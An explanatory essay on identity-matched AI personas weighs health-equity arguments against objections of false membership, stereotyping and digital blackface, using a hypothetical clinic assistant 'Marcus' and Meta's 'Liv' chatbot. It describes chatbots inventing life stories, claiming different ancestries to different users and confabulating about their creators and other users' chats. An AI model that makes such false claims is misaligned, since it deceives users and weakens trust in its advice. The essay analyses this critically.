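# Identity-matched AI personas: when shared identity builds trust and when it manipulates

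## What an identity-matched persona is

An AI persona is the name, character, voice and backstory that an AI system presents to its user. An identity-matched persona is built to resemble the user's social group or life experience, such as their race, gender, faith, dialect or history of illness. People are often more receptive to advice from someone in their own community, and some developers hope that chatbots can earn trust the same way. *Aisha* (Diallo, 2026) describes Onyx Impact's chatbot of the same name, which was trained on Black sources and meant to put Black identity at the forefront. In Saudi Arabia, a screening assistant for post-traumatic stress disorder called Molhim appears on screen as a figure in traditional dress. *Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent* (2026) presents this appearance as a support for cultural familiarity.

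### How a persona is made

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to produce new text. The same model can serve as a tutor, a bank's help desk or a fictional friend. The operator (the organisation deploying the system) sets the role by putting written instructions before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight.

For *Stereotypically Yours*, Claire, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a small companion chatbot. The user typed a name for the companion and chose its race and gender from a menu. Hidden instructions told the model to show personality, warmth and opinions and to keep its replies between 80 and 120 words. They also told it how to handle the subject of race.

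A persona's face can be a photograph or an animated figure, and adding a voice takes little more effort. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) gave a text-to-speech model a short clip from a recorded interview with an African American speaker, and the model read the chatbot's replies aloud in a voice and accent based on that clip.

The last component is a stored profile of the user, which gives the system something to match. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can open a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may omit details.

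### Four kinds of match

A persona can resemble its user in four ways:

- A **language match** means that the system uses the person's language, dialect or register.
- A **knowledge match** means that it knows their circumstances: local foods, clinics, customs, or the reasons people in the area have for distrusting doctors.
- An **appearance cue** is a name, face or voice that suggests membership of a group without stating it.
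- A **membership claim** is a statement by the system that it belongs to the group or has lived through something.

A hypothetical clinic, used as an example throughout, offers a text-message assistant to Black men with high blood pressure. One patient writes that his reading this morning was 150 over 95 and that he has been skipping his pills. The clinic could have set up the assistant in any of five versions, each matching the patient in one more way than the version before it.

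| Version | What the clinic adds | Sample reply (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Nothing | "That reading is above your target. Please take today's pill as prescribed and measure again tomorrow morning. If the medication causes side effects, the clinic can review it." |
| Language match | An everyday register close to the patient's own | "That's running high. Go ahead and take today's pill, then check it again in the morning. If it's got you feeling off, the clinic can switch it." |
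| Knowledge match | Facts about the neighbourhood and its history with the clinic | "That's running high. Go ahead and take today's pill. If you're wary of the clinic after how it's treated folks around here, the barbershop on Fifth checks pressure on Saturdays." |
| Appearance cue | The name Marcus and a picture of a middle-aged Black man | "Marcus here. That's running high. Go ahead and take today's pill. If you're wary of the clinic after how it's treated folks around here, the barbershop on Fifth checks pressure on Saturdays." |
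| Membership claim | A life story | "Marcus here. That's running high. I'm a Black man with high blood pressure too, and I skipped my pills until it scared me. Go ahead and take yours today. The barbershop on Fifth can check you Saturday." |

The medical advice hardly changes from top to bottom. Only the last reply contains a plain falsehood, since Marcus has no blood pressure.

The clinic can add the matches in a different order or leave some out. Finch and colleagues separated dialect from content. They took each reply in Standard American English and had a language model translate it into African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and sound system. The translation was meant to keep the meaning the same. They worded the translation instruction in three ways, which produced light, medium and heavy dialect. They set the voice separately, pairing the African American voice with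 all three strengths of dialect and with Standard American English.

Claire and colleagues similarly varied the membership claim. They instructed one version of their chatbot to enact its assigned race and bring it up naturally, and the other never to claim or imply a race, even when a user asked directly. The companion's name and chosen race stayed on screen beside the chat, so a user could see the appearance cue with or without the claim.

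Knowledge is harder to isolate. *The Impact of Linguistic and Cultural Congruity on Persuasion by Conversational Agents*, by Yin, Bickmore and Cortés, reports an early experiment with 43 bilingual adults that varied an exercise coach's language separately from its culture. The coach's "culture" combined looks, household background, music, life story and values. When a user was short of time, the Anglo-American coach, Katherine, suggested getting off the bus a stop early, while the Latina coach, Catalina, suggested exercising with family or friends. This design can show whether these features have an effect together, but not which of them is responsible.

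Users do not always separate the cues that a builder treats as separate. Participants in the same experiment rated the coaches as more Latina when they spoke Spanish, and some took the Spanish-speaking Katherine for a Latina regardless of her appearance. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual-health chatbot whose designers gave it no gender. But it wrote in Roman Urdu, in which speakers mark their own gender, and it used feminine forms for itself. Some users trusted it more because they perceived it as female. A clinic that wants to match only the patient's language may therefore introduce an appearance cue as well. If the assistant called the patient "brother" to sound friendly, it would also come close to making a membership claim.

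### Who decides on the match

A match can come about because the user picks it, because the operator assigns it, or because the system infers it.

People often choose or write the characters they talk to on companion apps such as Character.AI, though the choice is rarely theirs alone. About one in ten of the user posts analysed in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) dealt with a character whose identity had already been shaped by its creator or the wider community.

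Operators routinely assign personas. Anthropic states in its constitution for the Claude models that an operator may give Claude a different name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp". The Marcus version of the clinic's assistant would be this kind of persona with a racial identity added.

A model can infer a user's identity and adapt to it without anyone deciding that it should do so for that user. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) lists four signals a model can use: a first name, a dialect, earlier conversation, or an explicit note in memory. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of such signals when the user never states an identity. They wrote pairs of conversations that matched except for a few cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa,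 and ended each by asking for five film recommendations. With 50 pairs for each group, cues associated with Black users changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues associated with White users changed none of them significantly. This may be because the models' default answers already suit White users, though the experiment did not test that.

The result is relevant to the clinic, although the study tested film recommendations rather than personas and used models that were small by current standards. The version with "no persona" may drift towards matching a patient who mentions a holiday that signals their identity, and it may have matched some patients more closely than others from the start.

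The three routes can also mix. For example, *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an In-group Persona Agent that infers a user's main worry and then offers five invented characters who share it.

Some evidence suggests that people respond differently depending on whether they or the system adapt the persona. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, distinguish adaptability, which the user controls, from adaptivity, which the system starts by itself. They had 162 American adults chat with a companion bot for ten minutes. People who had generated their own avatar for the bot reported more rapport. People whose bot quietly mirrored their writing style were less satisfied than those whose bot kept one style throughout, and they judged it less adaptive even though it was adapting more. Neither the avatars nor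 the mirroring had to match anyone's race or community, so the study is better evidence about control over a persona than about shared identity.

### Why resemblance might matter

According to psychologist Donn Byrne's similarity-attraction theory, people respond more warmly to those who resemble them in almost any way, including opinions, personality or manner of speaking. On this theory, a persona can benefit from resemblance without sharing the user's group. A Marcus who shared the patient's dry humour might do as well as one who shared his race.

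Social identity theory, developed by Henri Tajfel and John Turner, holds that people draw part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to, and that they tend to favour fellow members over outsiders. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) similarly defines identity as a person's sense of self as a member of a social category, together with the norms for how members act. The paper is about simulated survey respondents, but it also notes that everyone has several identities and that which one is active depends on the situation. In its hypothetical example, a resident ignores a flood warning texted by the city but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks. The clinic's patient is a Black man, and he may also be a father, a bus driver and a Baptist. A persona that matches his race could miss the identity he has in mind when he thinks about his pills.

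Both theories concern people. A line of research known as "computers are social actors", which Clifford Nass and colleagues began in the 1990s, connects them to machines. Its main finding is that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know computers have no feelings. In one experiment by Reeves and Nass (1996), people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did, much as they would be kinder when judging someone to their face.

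People can be polite to a machine without accepting it as a member of their group. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) suggests that theories of social identity may extend to chatbots, because people trusted a chatbot less when it opposed whatever position they took. But a partner who contradicts everything is irritating whatever group it seems to belong to, and the paper notes that the constant opposition looked inconsistent to users.

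### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

A match might produce rapport, reliance or both. Rapport is mutual attention, warmth and ease between the parties to a conversation. Reliance is how often a user accepts the system's suggestions, measured by behaviour. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, for instance, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) counted how often people clicked a button to use a model's answer and how often they chose to answer the question themselves. Either can occur without the other, as when a patient enjoys talking to Marcus but keeps skipping his pills.

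Three more terms describe how the influence works. Persuasion, the broadest, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, without force. Anthropic's constitution defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to, and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. Under this definition, a chatbot that plays a part at the user's request does not deceive, but Marcus does if the patient believes his story. It is less clear whether the picture and the name deceive, since they aren't assertions, but the constitution also rules out false impressions created by misleading implication.

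The constitution defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, roughly the capacity to weigh reasons and decide. It lists evidence, demonstrations, sound argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest among the legitimate means. Philosophers disagree about which means are illegitimate. The working definition here is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgment.

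That definition is awkward to apply to a shared identity. A standard model in psychology, which Yin and colleagues used to interpret their results, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think hard about the message, and on the peripheral route, they go by cues such as who is delivering it. A familiar face and a doctor's white coat both work mainly on the peripheral route. Few people would call the coat manipulative, perhaps because it is usually good evidence that its wearer knows medicine. It is much less clear that Marcus's face is evidence of anything the patient needs to know.

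### The question in dispute

People disagree about whether an AI system should resemble its user to win trust, and how far the resemblance should go. Supporters argue that if a familiar persona gets accurate advice to people whom institutions have failed, withholding it harms their health. They would consider using Marcus, and some might defend his life story. Opponents argue that a machine belongs to no community, so a persona that suggests otherwise misleads users and is liable to caricature them. Some people in between would keep the everyday language and the barbershop tip but drop the face and biography, while others would let the patient and his community choose the persona.

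## The case for AI that shares the user's identity

Many of the people who argue for matched personas design health software for groups with poor access to care. Their reasons combine into an argument with five premises:

1. Some communities fare badly with health services and have reason to distrust them. Advice from one of their own members can help.
2. Too few of those members work in health care.
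3. Software can supply a match at any hour and at low cost.
4. An AI system without a stated identity is not neutral, because users tend to think of it as White.
5. People who want a system that resembles them should be able to have one.

The conclusion is that operators should offer matched personas, at least to communities that institutions have served badly.

The first four premises are empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them, while the fifth is moral. The conclusion also depends on a second moral judgment, that better health for these communities outweighs whatever is wrong with a machine that looks or talks like one of their members. Someone could accept all four empirical premises and still reject Marcus, the clinic's invented Black assistant, because they object to the pretence.

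### The shortage of matched messengers

The case usually starts with the small number of Black doctors in the United States. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2018), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, report that Black people make up about 13% of the population but only 4% of physicians. A more recent paper, *County-Level Analysis of the Health Impact of Black Physicians in Georgia*, puts the share of physicians who are Black at less than 6%. Even if Black doctors saw only Black patients, and each saw as many patients as the average doctor, they could care for fewer than half of the Black population.

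African-American men live 4.5 years less on average than non-Hispanic White men. According to Alsan and colleagues, about 60% of the gap between Black and White men comes from chronic diseases that preventive care can often avert or control. Black men are also six percentage points less likely to visit a doctor and eight points less likely to report a flu shot, and insurance and education do not fully explain the difference. Part of the reason may be mistrust, whose history includes the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in Black men without treating it. In Alsan and colleagues' Oakland trial, Black men took up more preventive care after they met a Black doctor.

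A survey in the same paper asked 1,490 Black and White men to choose a doctor by race. About half of each group chose a doctor of their own race as the most qualified, but nearly 65% of Black men and 70% of White men did so when asked who would understand their concerns. This suggests that they expected a doctor like themselves to be more understanding, rather than more skilled. A persona's face doesn't provide that understanding by itself, so the survey supports a knowledge match at least as well as it supports Marcus's picture.

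The count of doctors may also overstate the shortage, because a peer messenger (someone from the audience's own community who delivers advice) does not need a medical degree. Wilson-Howard, Vilaro and colleagues (2021) point out in *Development of a Credible Virtual Clinician Promoting Colorectal Cancer Screening* that community health workers and patient navigators have long promoted cancer screening among Black men. The barber on Fifth could do some of this work, but he has a shop to run and can't answer texts in the middle of the night.

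### Supplying the match with software

Cooks, Duke and colleagues (2022), in *Telehealth and racial disparities in colorectal cancer screening*, argue that matching patients and clinicians by race is hard in person and that technology offers new ways to do it. They tested ALEX, an animated clinician that encourages people to screen for bowel cancer with a home stool test. Designers can easily change ALEX's race and gender, and a virtual clinician can reach many people more cheaply. In this trial, however, the match had no statistically significant effect on people's intention to get screened.

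Voice has been one of the expensive parts of an identity-matched persona, because an actor has to record every new line. In *Voice and Choice*, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) looked for the synthetic voices closest to a human recording in speed, pitch and pitch variation. In two experiments, Black adults reported equivalent intentions to get screened whether they heard the recording or the synthetic voice. A synthetic voice lets an assistant say something new to each patient without another recording session.

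Wilson-Howard and colleagues describe how 25 Black men helped develop a Black male version of ALEX. One said an early version looked like a mummy, and others wanted him in a white coat. The team gave him a lab coat and a stethoscope, reworked his face and movements, and hired a Black male voice actor. In the final group, one man thought ALEX was "pretty cool, since he was a brother", and another said he could talk to him "better than I can a live doctor". But that group included only seven Black men, and an earlier participant had thought a real person should do the job. The team responded by adding a video in which a Black physician introduces ALEX.

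That process lasted 18 months, so the low cost is the cost of each further conversation once someone has paid for the design. A Brazilian project took even longer. *A Transgender Chatbot (Amanda Selfie) to Create Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Demand Among Adolescents* (Massa, Ferraz and colleagues, 2023) describes 21 months of work on a chatbot that told teenagers about PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. The team designed Amanda as a Black transgender woman and peer educator, hoping that a persona from a stigmatised group would affirm transgender women and create empathy with people who often have less access to care. Her speech drew on Pajubá, a vocabulary with African roots that Brazil's transgender community uses, and a transgender writer and young participants reworked the health workers' text. She also had blue skin and futuristic clothes, partly to mark her as a robot.

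Teenagers interviewed about the chatbot Amanda accepted it well, but human peer educators on social media got better results. Among adolescents in the target group, 14.6% of those identified through Amanda started PrEP, against 25.1% of those identified through the peer educators. People were not randomly assigned to the chatbot or the educators, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to talk to a chatbot. Amanda's audience included more transgender girls than the project's other outreach did, but it was also Whiter and better educated. Giving a chatbot a persona from a marginalised group therefore doesn't guarantee that it will reach the members of that group with the least access to care.

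Language models have since made personas faster to design. The agent that Oh and colleagues built writes five candidate personas from a short opening chat. This saves months of work, but community members could use those months to object to design details such as a mummy's face.

Oh and colleagues also make a different case for matching. According to research on peer support in mental health, people gain hope, validation and a sense of not being alone from someone who has been through the same thing. Most earlier chatbots imitated only a user's tone or traits, so theirs tells a personal story. It might say that it felt overwhelmed at its own job a few years ago and found that short walks helped. Users reported more rapport with it than with a chatbot that had no persona. ALEX's designers can make their case with a face and a voice, but this case depends on the chatbot claiming to belong to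 the user's group.

### Why no persona may be neutral

According to the neutrality argument, leaving identity out of an AI system needs as much justification as adding a persona like Marcus, because both are decisions about whom the system resembles. A designer who omits the name, face and life story still has to choose a dialect, a level of formality and a stock of examples. Users infer the rest from those choices and from what they already believe about AI. If most of them infer the same identity, the system resembles some users more than others from the start.

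In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal argue that people tend to picture intelligent, professional or powerful machines as White because their culture attributes those qualities mainly to White people. A University of Cambridge summary of their work describes this pattern in stock images, film robots and the dialects of virtual assistants.

*The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026) reports five main studies and eight supplementary ones on whether the public sees AI as White when it has no face, voice, name or body. Dolan (2026) describes the methods in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*. The first study recruited 459 US adults, with equal numbers of White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino participants. From a list of six racial and ethnic groups, participants chose the one they associated with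 each of six technologies, including chatbots, self-driving cars and AI in general. On average, they chose White for 72% of the technologies. The researchers compared this with a benchmark of 50%, which was demanding given six options.

A fixed list might have pushed people into naming a race they would not otherwise have thought of. In the next study, 465 adults from the same four groups answered in their own words. They gave a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were White, so just over half of all answers named White. The tendency held in both studies whatever the participant's race. It also appeared in Japan and India, where White people are a tiny minority, so people there were not simply assuming that AI is the same race as the local majority.

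Dolan also reports that the association went with greater trust in AI recommendations. People gave less intellectually demanding work to a system described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems described as trained on data from White adults or whose data source was unspecified. This result is perhaps the best evidence for the neutrality argument, because people seem to have treated the unlabelled system much like the one labelled as trained on White adults' data.

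The evidence has limits. Even the open question asked people to think about race, which they may never do while asking a chatbot about their blood pressure. In one supplementary study that offered a "no race" button, people who still picked a race were more likely to pick White, but this result excludes everyone who pressed the button. Some of the answers may also describe who builds and uses AI, which the researchers suggest is one source of the association. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* reports that researchers disagree about whether racial biases towards humanoid robots persist outside the laboratory.

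A larger problem for supporters is that these studies do not show that matching would help. If people trust AI more when they think of it as White, and people of every race tend to think of it that way, then Marcus could seem more familiar but less authoritative. Supporters can reply that this penalty is a prejudice designers should not accommodate. According to the University of Cambridge summary, Cave and Dihal similarly want people to challenge depictions of AI as White. But that is a moral argument about representation, and it would hold even if Marcus persuaded fewer patients to take their pills.

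### What users choose

Supporters can also point to what people choose when given options. Maxim and colleagues asked 317 Black adults who were overdue for bowel cancer screening to choose an assistant from four pictures. The Black woman was chosen by 58%, the Black man by 30%, the White woman by 8% and the White man by 4%, so nearly nine in ten chose an assistant of their own race.

The preference for a full match was weaker among men. While 84% of the women chose the Black woman, only 53% of the men chose the Black man, and 32% chose the Black woman. If the clinic assigned Marcus to every Black man on its list, it might give almost half of them a persona they wouldn't have chosen.

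The participants also chose how to receive the information, and about half preferred plain text to an interactive character. Every figure on the menu had a race, and participants gave up nothing by choosing one, so the study shows which picture people liked best but provides little evidence of how much the match mattered to them. Maxim and colleagues call for controlled experiments on whether a personalised assistant improves health.

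People want many things that a clinic has no duty to provide, so preferences alone do not establish the moral premise. The usual reason to respect this preference is that patients should have a say in who advises them on their own bodies, and many already choose a human doctor partly because of shared identity. This argument supports offering Marcus on a menu much more than assigning him without asking.

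The argument from choice also applies to everyone. In the survey by Alsan and colleagues, White men were slightly more likely than Black men to choose a doctor of their own race as the one who would understand them. A supporter who relies on choice alone would have to offer White patients a White assistant on the same terms. A supporter who wants to treat the two groups differently has to use the first premise and argue that the match is a remedy for communities that institutions have failed.

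### Training more clinicians instead

An obvious objection is that a shortage of Black doctors calls for more Black doctors. *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health* links concordance, a characteristic shared by patient and provider, to better communication and trust. The evidence on clinical outcomes is less consistent. The review warns against treating concordance as a substitute for good care, and recommends a more representative workforce, as well as better communication training and less bias among the clinicians patients already see. A simulated Black clinician provides none of these and could give a health system an excuse to delay them.

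Supporters can answer that patients need help before the workforce changes. A patient with a blood pressure reading of 150 over 95 has to decide today whether to take his pill. Alsan and colleagues cite figures showing that Black students made up less than 7% of recent medical graduates. If that share held, the Black share of doctors would still be only about half the Black share of the population even after new graduates had replaced every doctor in the country. *County-Level Analysis of the Health Impact of Black Physicians in Georgia* cites a National Academies report that found little progress on racial equity in health care over 20 years.

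They can add that software and staff need not compete. Maxim and colleagues found that 64% of the adults they surveyed wanted a human doctor to introduce the assistant. In Brazil, Massa and colleagues found that more adolescents started PrEP when a conversation with a health professional accompanied the chatbot. This is a good answer as long as the assistant adds to what human staff do. It would not justify a clinic paying for Marcus with money set aside for a community health worker.

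## The case against: false membership and caricature

Some opponents would reject Marcus even if no community health worker lost a job to him. Their first objection is that a machine has no race, faith or past, so a persona that claims them says something false. The second is that the portrait is a stereotype, because language models learn about groups from text that stereotypes them. The third is that a company profits from a community's voice without employing its people or answering to them. Answering one objection does not answer the others. If members of the community wrote Marcus's whole script, that might address the stereotyping, but his claim to have high blood pressure would still be false.

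### Meta's "Liv"

All three objections came up in January 2025 over a chatbot called Liv. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had created Liv in 2023 as one of 28 AI characters, many of which failed to attract users. People began chatting with the old characters again after a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. Meta had labelled Liv's account as AI, and the profile read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller".

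Columnist Karen Attiah interviewed Liv by direct message and described the exchange in *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (The Washington Post, 2025). Liv greeted her with "spill the tea" and said its full name was Olivia Thompson and that it lived in suburban Chicago with a wife and two children. It described its mother as White, with Irish and Polish ancestry, and its father as African American, from a Georgia family. When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, Liv mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's famous fried chicken and collard greens, even though it described its mother as the White parent.

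Liv described different families to other users and told some that it was Ethiopian and Italian. The journalist Parker Molloy posted that Liv had described growing up in an Italian American home and had attributed its African American English to its wife. Attiah had not told the bot her race.

Liv's profile disappeared that Friday, while the two were still exchanging messages. Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, reports that a Meta spokeswoman told CNN the accounts belonged to an early experiment with AI characters. She said Meta was removing them to fix a bug that stopped people from blocking them. In that explanation, Meta did not concede the criticism.

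Liv's most widely quoted answers were about its own making. It described a team of ten White men, one White woman and one Asian man, and attributed the change in its family story to "demographic guessing tools" supplied by its developers. These answers are not evidence of how Meta built Liv. A language model will produce plausible answers about its developers, just as it will about a family, and it usually has no record of who worked on it. Leading questions make such answers less reliable. When Attiah asked why Liv had told her friend a different story, it immediately confirmed the other conversation and supplied a motive, although a chatbot normally cannot see other people's chats.

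A second Meta persona, "Grandpa Brian", presented itself to CNN's Allison Morrow as a retired Black entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938. According to Ma, it first claimed to draw on a real man named Brian and 99 other people, then called its biography entirely fictional. It also credited an African American consultant. Attiah warned her readers not to take Liv's answers as fact. She added that Meta's AI advisory team really was all White men, but that team is a separate body, and its makeup is not evidence of who wrote Liv.

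The transcripts are good evidence that Liv claimed different ancestries to different users, which is damaging in itself. The inconsistency might be chance, since a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next. The model might also have picked up on cues in the users' messages, as models did in the film-recommendation experiment by Yan and colleagues. A handful of screenshots isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

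### A member with no past

The objection to false membership is that a persona lacks what gives people a reason to listen to a real peer. Suppose the barber on Fifth tells the patient that he used to skip his pills too. The barber is speaking from experience. He also uses the same clinic and faces the same risks, and his customers can confront him if his advice turns out badly. Marcus can say the same thing, but he has no such experience, faces none of those risks and can't be held accountable.

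This argument applies to the membership claim, and perhaps to the name and picture that hint at it, but not to a language or knowledge match. It applies whichever group the persona claims to belong to, so a White Marcus with a White life story would be just as false.

The usual reply is that a labelled character is fiction, and that nobody accuses a novelist of lying. Attiah answers in The Washington Post that a character needs a consistent story, which Liv did not have. This is not the best answer, because better engineering could supply the consistency, making a persona like Marcus more believable than Liv but no more honest. Nuance Labs, a Seattle company, already advertises its video persona Emma as having "one face, one voice, one temperament".

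A better answer considers how the operator uses the story. A novelist asks readers to imagine something, but the clinic offers Marcus's scare as a reason for its patient to take a pill. If the patient believes the story, he is acting on false testimony. If he knows it is invented, it gives him no reason to take the pill, though it may still influence him. The fiction reply therefore works for a companion whose user has asked it to play a part, but not for a life story that an operator invents to support advice.

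### How models portray groups

Liv's fried chicken is an anecdote, but researchers have also measured how models write when told to be someone from a particular group. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) asked models to describe people from various groups, then identified the words that distinguished each group's descriptions from those of a default group, such as White people or men. Given the same prompts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced more racial stereotypes than human writers did.

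In *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues at Penn State made a larger comparison with newer models. They collected answers from 126 Americans to six open questions, such as "Please describe your average day," then told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 to answer as people with the same demographics. They tried four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This gave 1,512 artificial personas.

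The table shows some of the words that most distinguished each group from White people, first in the models' answers and then in the human ones.

| Group | Models playing the group | People from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, jazz, uplift | skills, career, tech, friends |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, kimchi | math, anime, games, student |
| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, roots | technical, science, God, design |

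Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* gives the example of a model playing a 50-year-old African American woman. The model brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real woman might mention one or two of these, but people in the survey talked more about work, parenting, volunteering and their health.

The stereotypes were mostly flattering, which makes them harder for a filter to catch. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the models' Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, while the Hispanic participants averaged 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the overall pattern "algorithmic othering", in which the model makes a minority identity highly visible and the individual less believable.

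One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers told the models which race to play but avoided drawing the participants' attention to race, so the models were more likely to mention it. But the prompt alone can't explain why the White personas' answers varied much more than the other personas' answers, because all the personas had the same kind of prompt. The study scored how far apart a group's answers were in meaning. When the prompt gave only a persona's race, White personas scored 1.68, Black personas 1.39 and Asian personas 1.11, while the human groups all scored between 1.86 and 1.97.

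*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) offers two explanations for results like these. First, text on the internet rarely records who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" may well come from a sighted writer, so the model learns what outsiders say about the group. Second, training rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which favours typical answers over unusual ones.

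They tested both ideas on four models with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. Some participants wrote as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' answers resembled more. For the question of what it is like to have a given identity in America, they made 24 comparisons per persona, using six measures on each model. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. One GPT-4 answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

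This experiment gives only limited support to the charge that a model playing a Black man sounds like a White man's impression of one, because Black personas were not among the clearest cases. The evidence for flattening is much broader. All four models gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five available positions.

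Caricature might also affect how users see themselves. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, had 92 American adults rate themselves on 20 personality traits, chat with GPT-4o for five to 15 minutes, and rate themselves again. Among the 46 who discussed personal topics, self-ratings moved towards the model's measured traits and became more similar to one another. Most of these participants noticed no change. The shift was small, with the average distance from the model falling from 4.19 to 3.83 on a scale that could run to 20. The result makes it plausible that a stereotyped persona could influence a user's idea of their own group, but the study tested personality rather than race, covered a single conversation, and didn't use such a persona.

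### What a persona does to the answers

Telling a model to be a Black man from the neighbourhood may give it a stereotyped manner without helping it draw on knowledge that would improve its advice. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested a similar effect by asking models about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria, with and without ten assigned personas. With personas, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 10.4, while two other models became less accurate. One model scored 93.2% with no persona and five or six points lower with every persona.

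The biggest single gain, 12.8 points, came from telling a model to be a professor. According to the paper, this prompts a more careful answer but adds no cultural knowledge. The same would apply to Marcus. If the model doesn't know about the barbershop, a new name won't help, and the clinic has to supply that fact.

Matching also requires the system to know or guess who the patient is, and that information can change the medical content of its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added a short demographic description to clinical questions while keeping the clinical facts fixed. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. The rate varied widely between models, and the descriptions were deliberately artificial, so the figure measures how easily answers can change, not how often this happens to patients.

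Even a general instruction to be inclusive can lead models to add irrelevant demographic details and, occasionally, to rely on stereotypes. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models on medical exam questions. With such an instruction, 33.1% of answers included a demographic detail that the question had not mentioned, compared with 0.7% without it. Most additions were harmless, and accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. But 0.9% of answers relied on a stereotype in their reasoning, while none did without the instruction.

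The effect can also be hard for a user to see. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models programming questions with cues about who was asking. References to the user's nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the final answers than in the models' reasoning, while greetings that the researchers counted as demographic markers were 46.2 points more common. A programmer could therefore get a familiar greeting with no sign of what prompted it.

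These results depend on how identity is signalled to the model. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or race to seven models. Explicit statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did, and switching cues could change which groups appeared to get different answers. Experiments that state a user's race may therefore exaggerate the differences that occur in ordinary use. They are more representative of a persona like Marcus, because the operator writes Marcus's race into the instructions.

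### Whether caricature can be cured

Supporters reply that these problems come from careless design, and there is some evidence for that. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models often stereotype marginalised groups, especially non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people, but that the amount of stereotyping varied significantly with the wording of the persona prompt. Wang and colleagues often got answers closer to those of real Black participants when they gave the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man". Designers may therefore get better results by prompting a model with "Marcus" than with "a Black man with high blood pressure".

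Variety was harder to restore. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random, but the text turned to nonsense before its ideas became as varied as people's. They expect the problem to persist in newer models as long as developers train on web text in the usual way. The models they tested date from 2023, so newer ones might do better, but an operator would have to test for it.

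In *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), Nuance Labs argues that averaging many people produces a muted face and that aiming at a label such as "joy" produces a cartoon. It therefore based Emma's face, voice and mannerisms on one actress. The same method could make Marcus less of a stereotype, but it would weaken the reason for having him, because the more particular he becomes, the less he has in common with any given patient beyond race.

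Community authors can help too, as they did with the Brazilian chatbot Amanda. Researchers at Penn State also want communities to check the personas that represent them. But authors can approve only the lines they see, and a language model generates the rest. Designers can still reduce caricature, so the objection should carry less weight when the people a persona portrays have checked and approved its actual conversations. Liv's conversations suggest that Meta had no effective check of this kind.

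### Digital blackface and who profits

In nineteenth-century American minstrel shows, White performers blackened their faces and played Black people as comic types for paying audiences. The term "digital blackface" compares some online behavior to those shows. Attiah defines it in The Washington Post as White and other non-Black people adopting Black speech, images, emotional style and stereotypes. She writes that Black academics have warned about it for more than a decade, and that technology companies now use it to increase engagement while Black creators remain underpaid.

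The charge concerns both caricature and ownership. The ownership complaint can hold even when the imitation is accurate, because it can still take attention and income from the people it copies. Hill (2026) reports in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* that both platforms were acting against AI-generated influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent.

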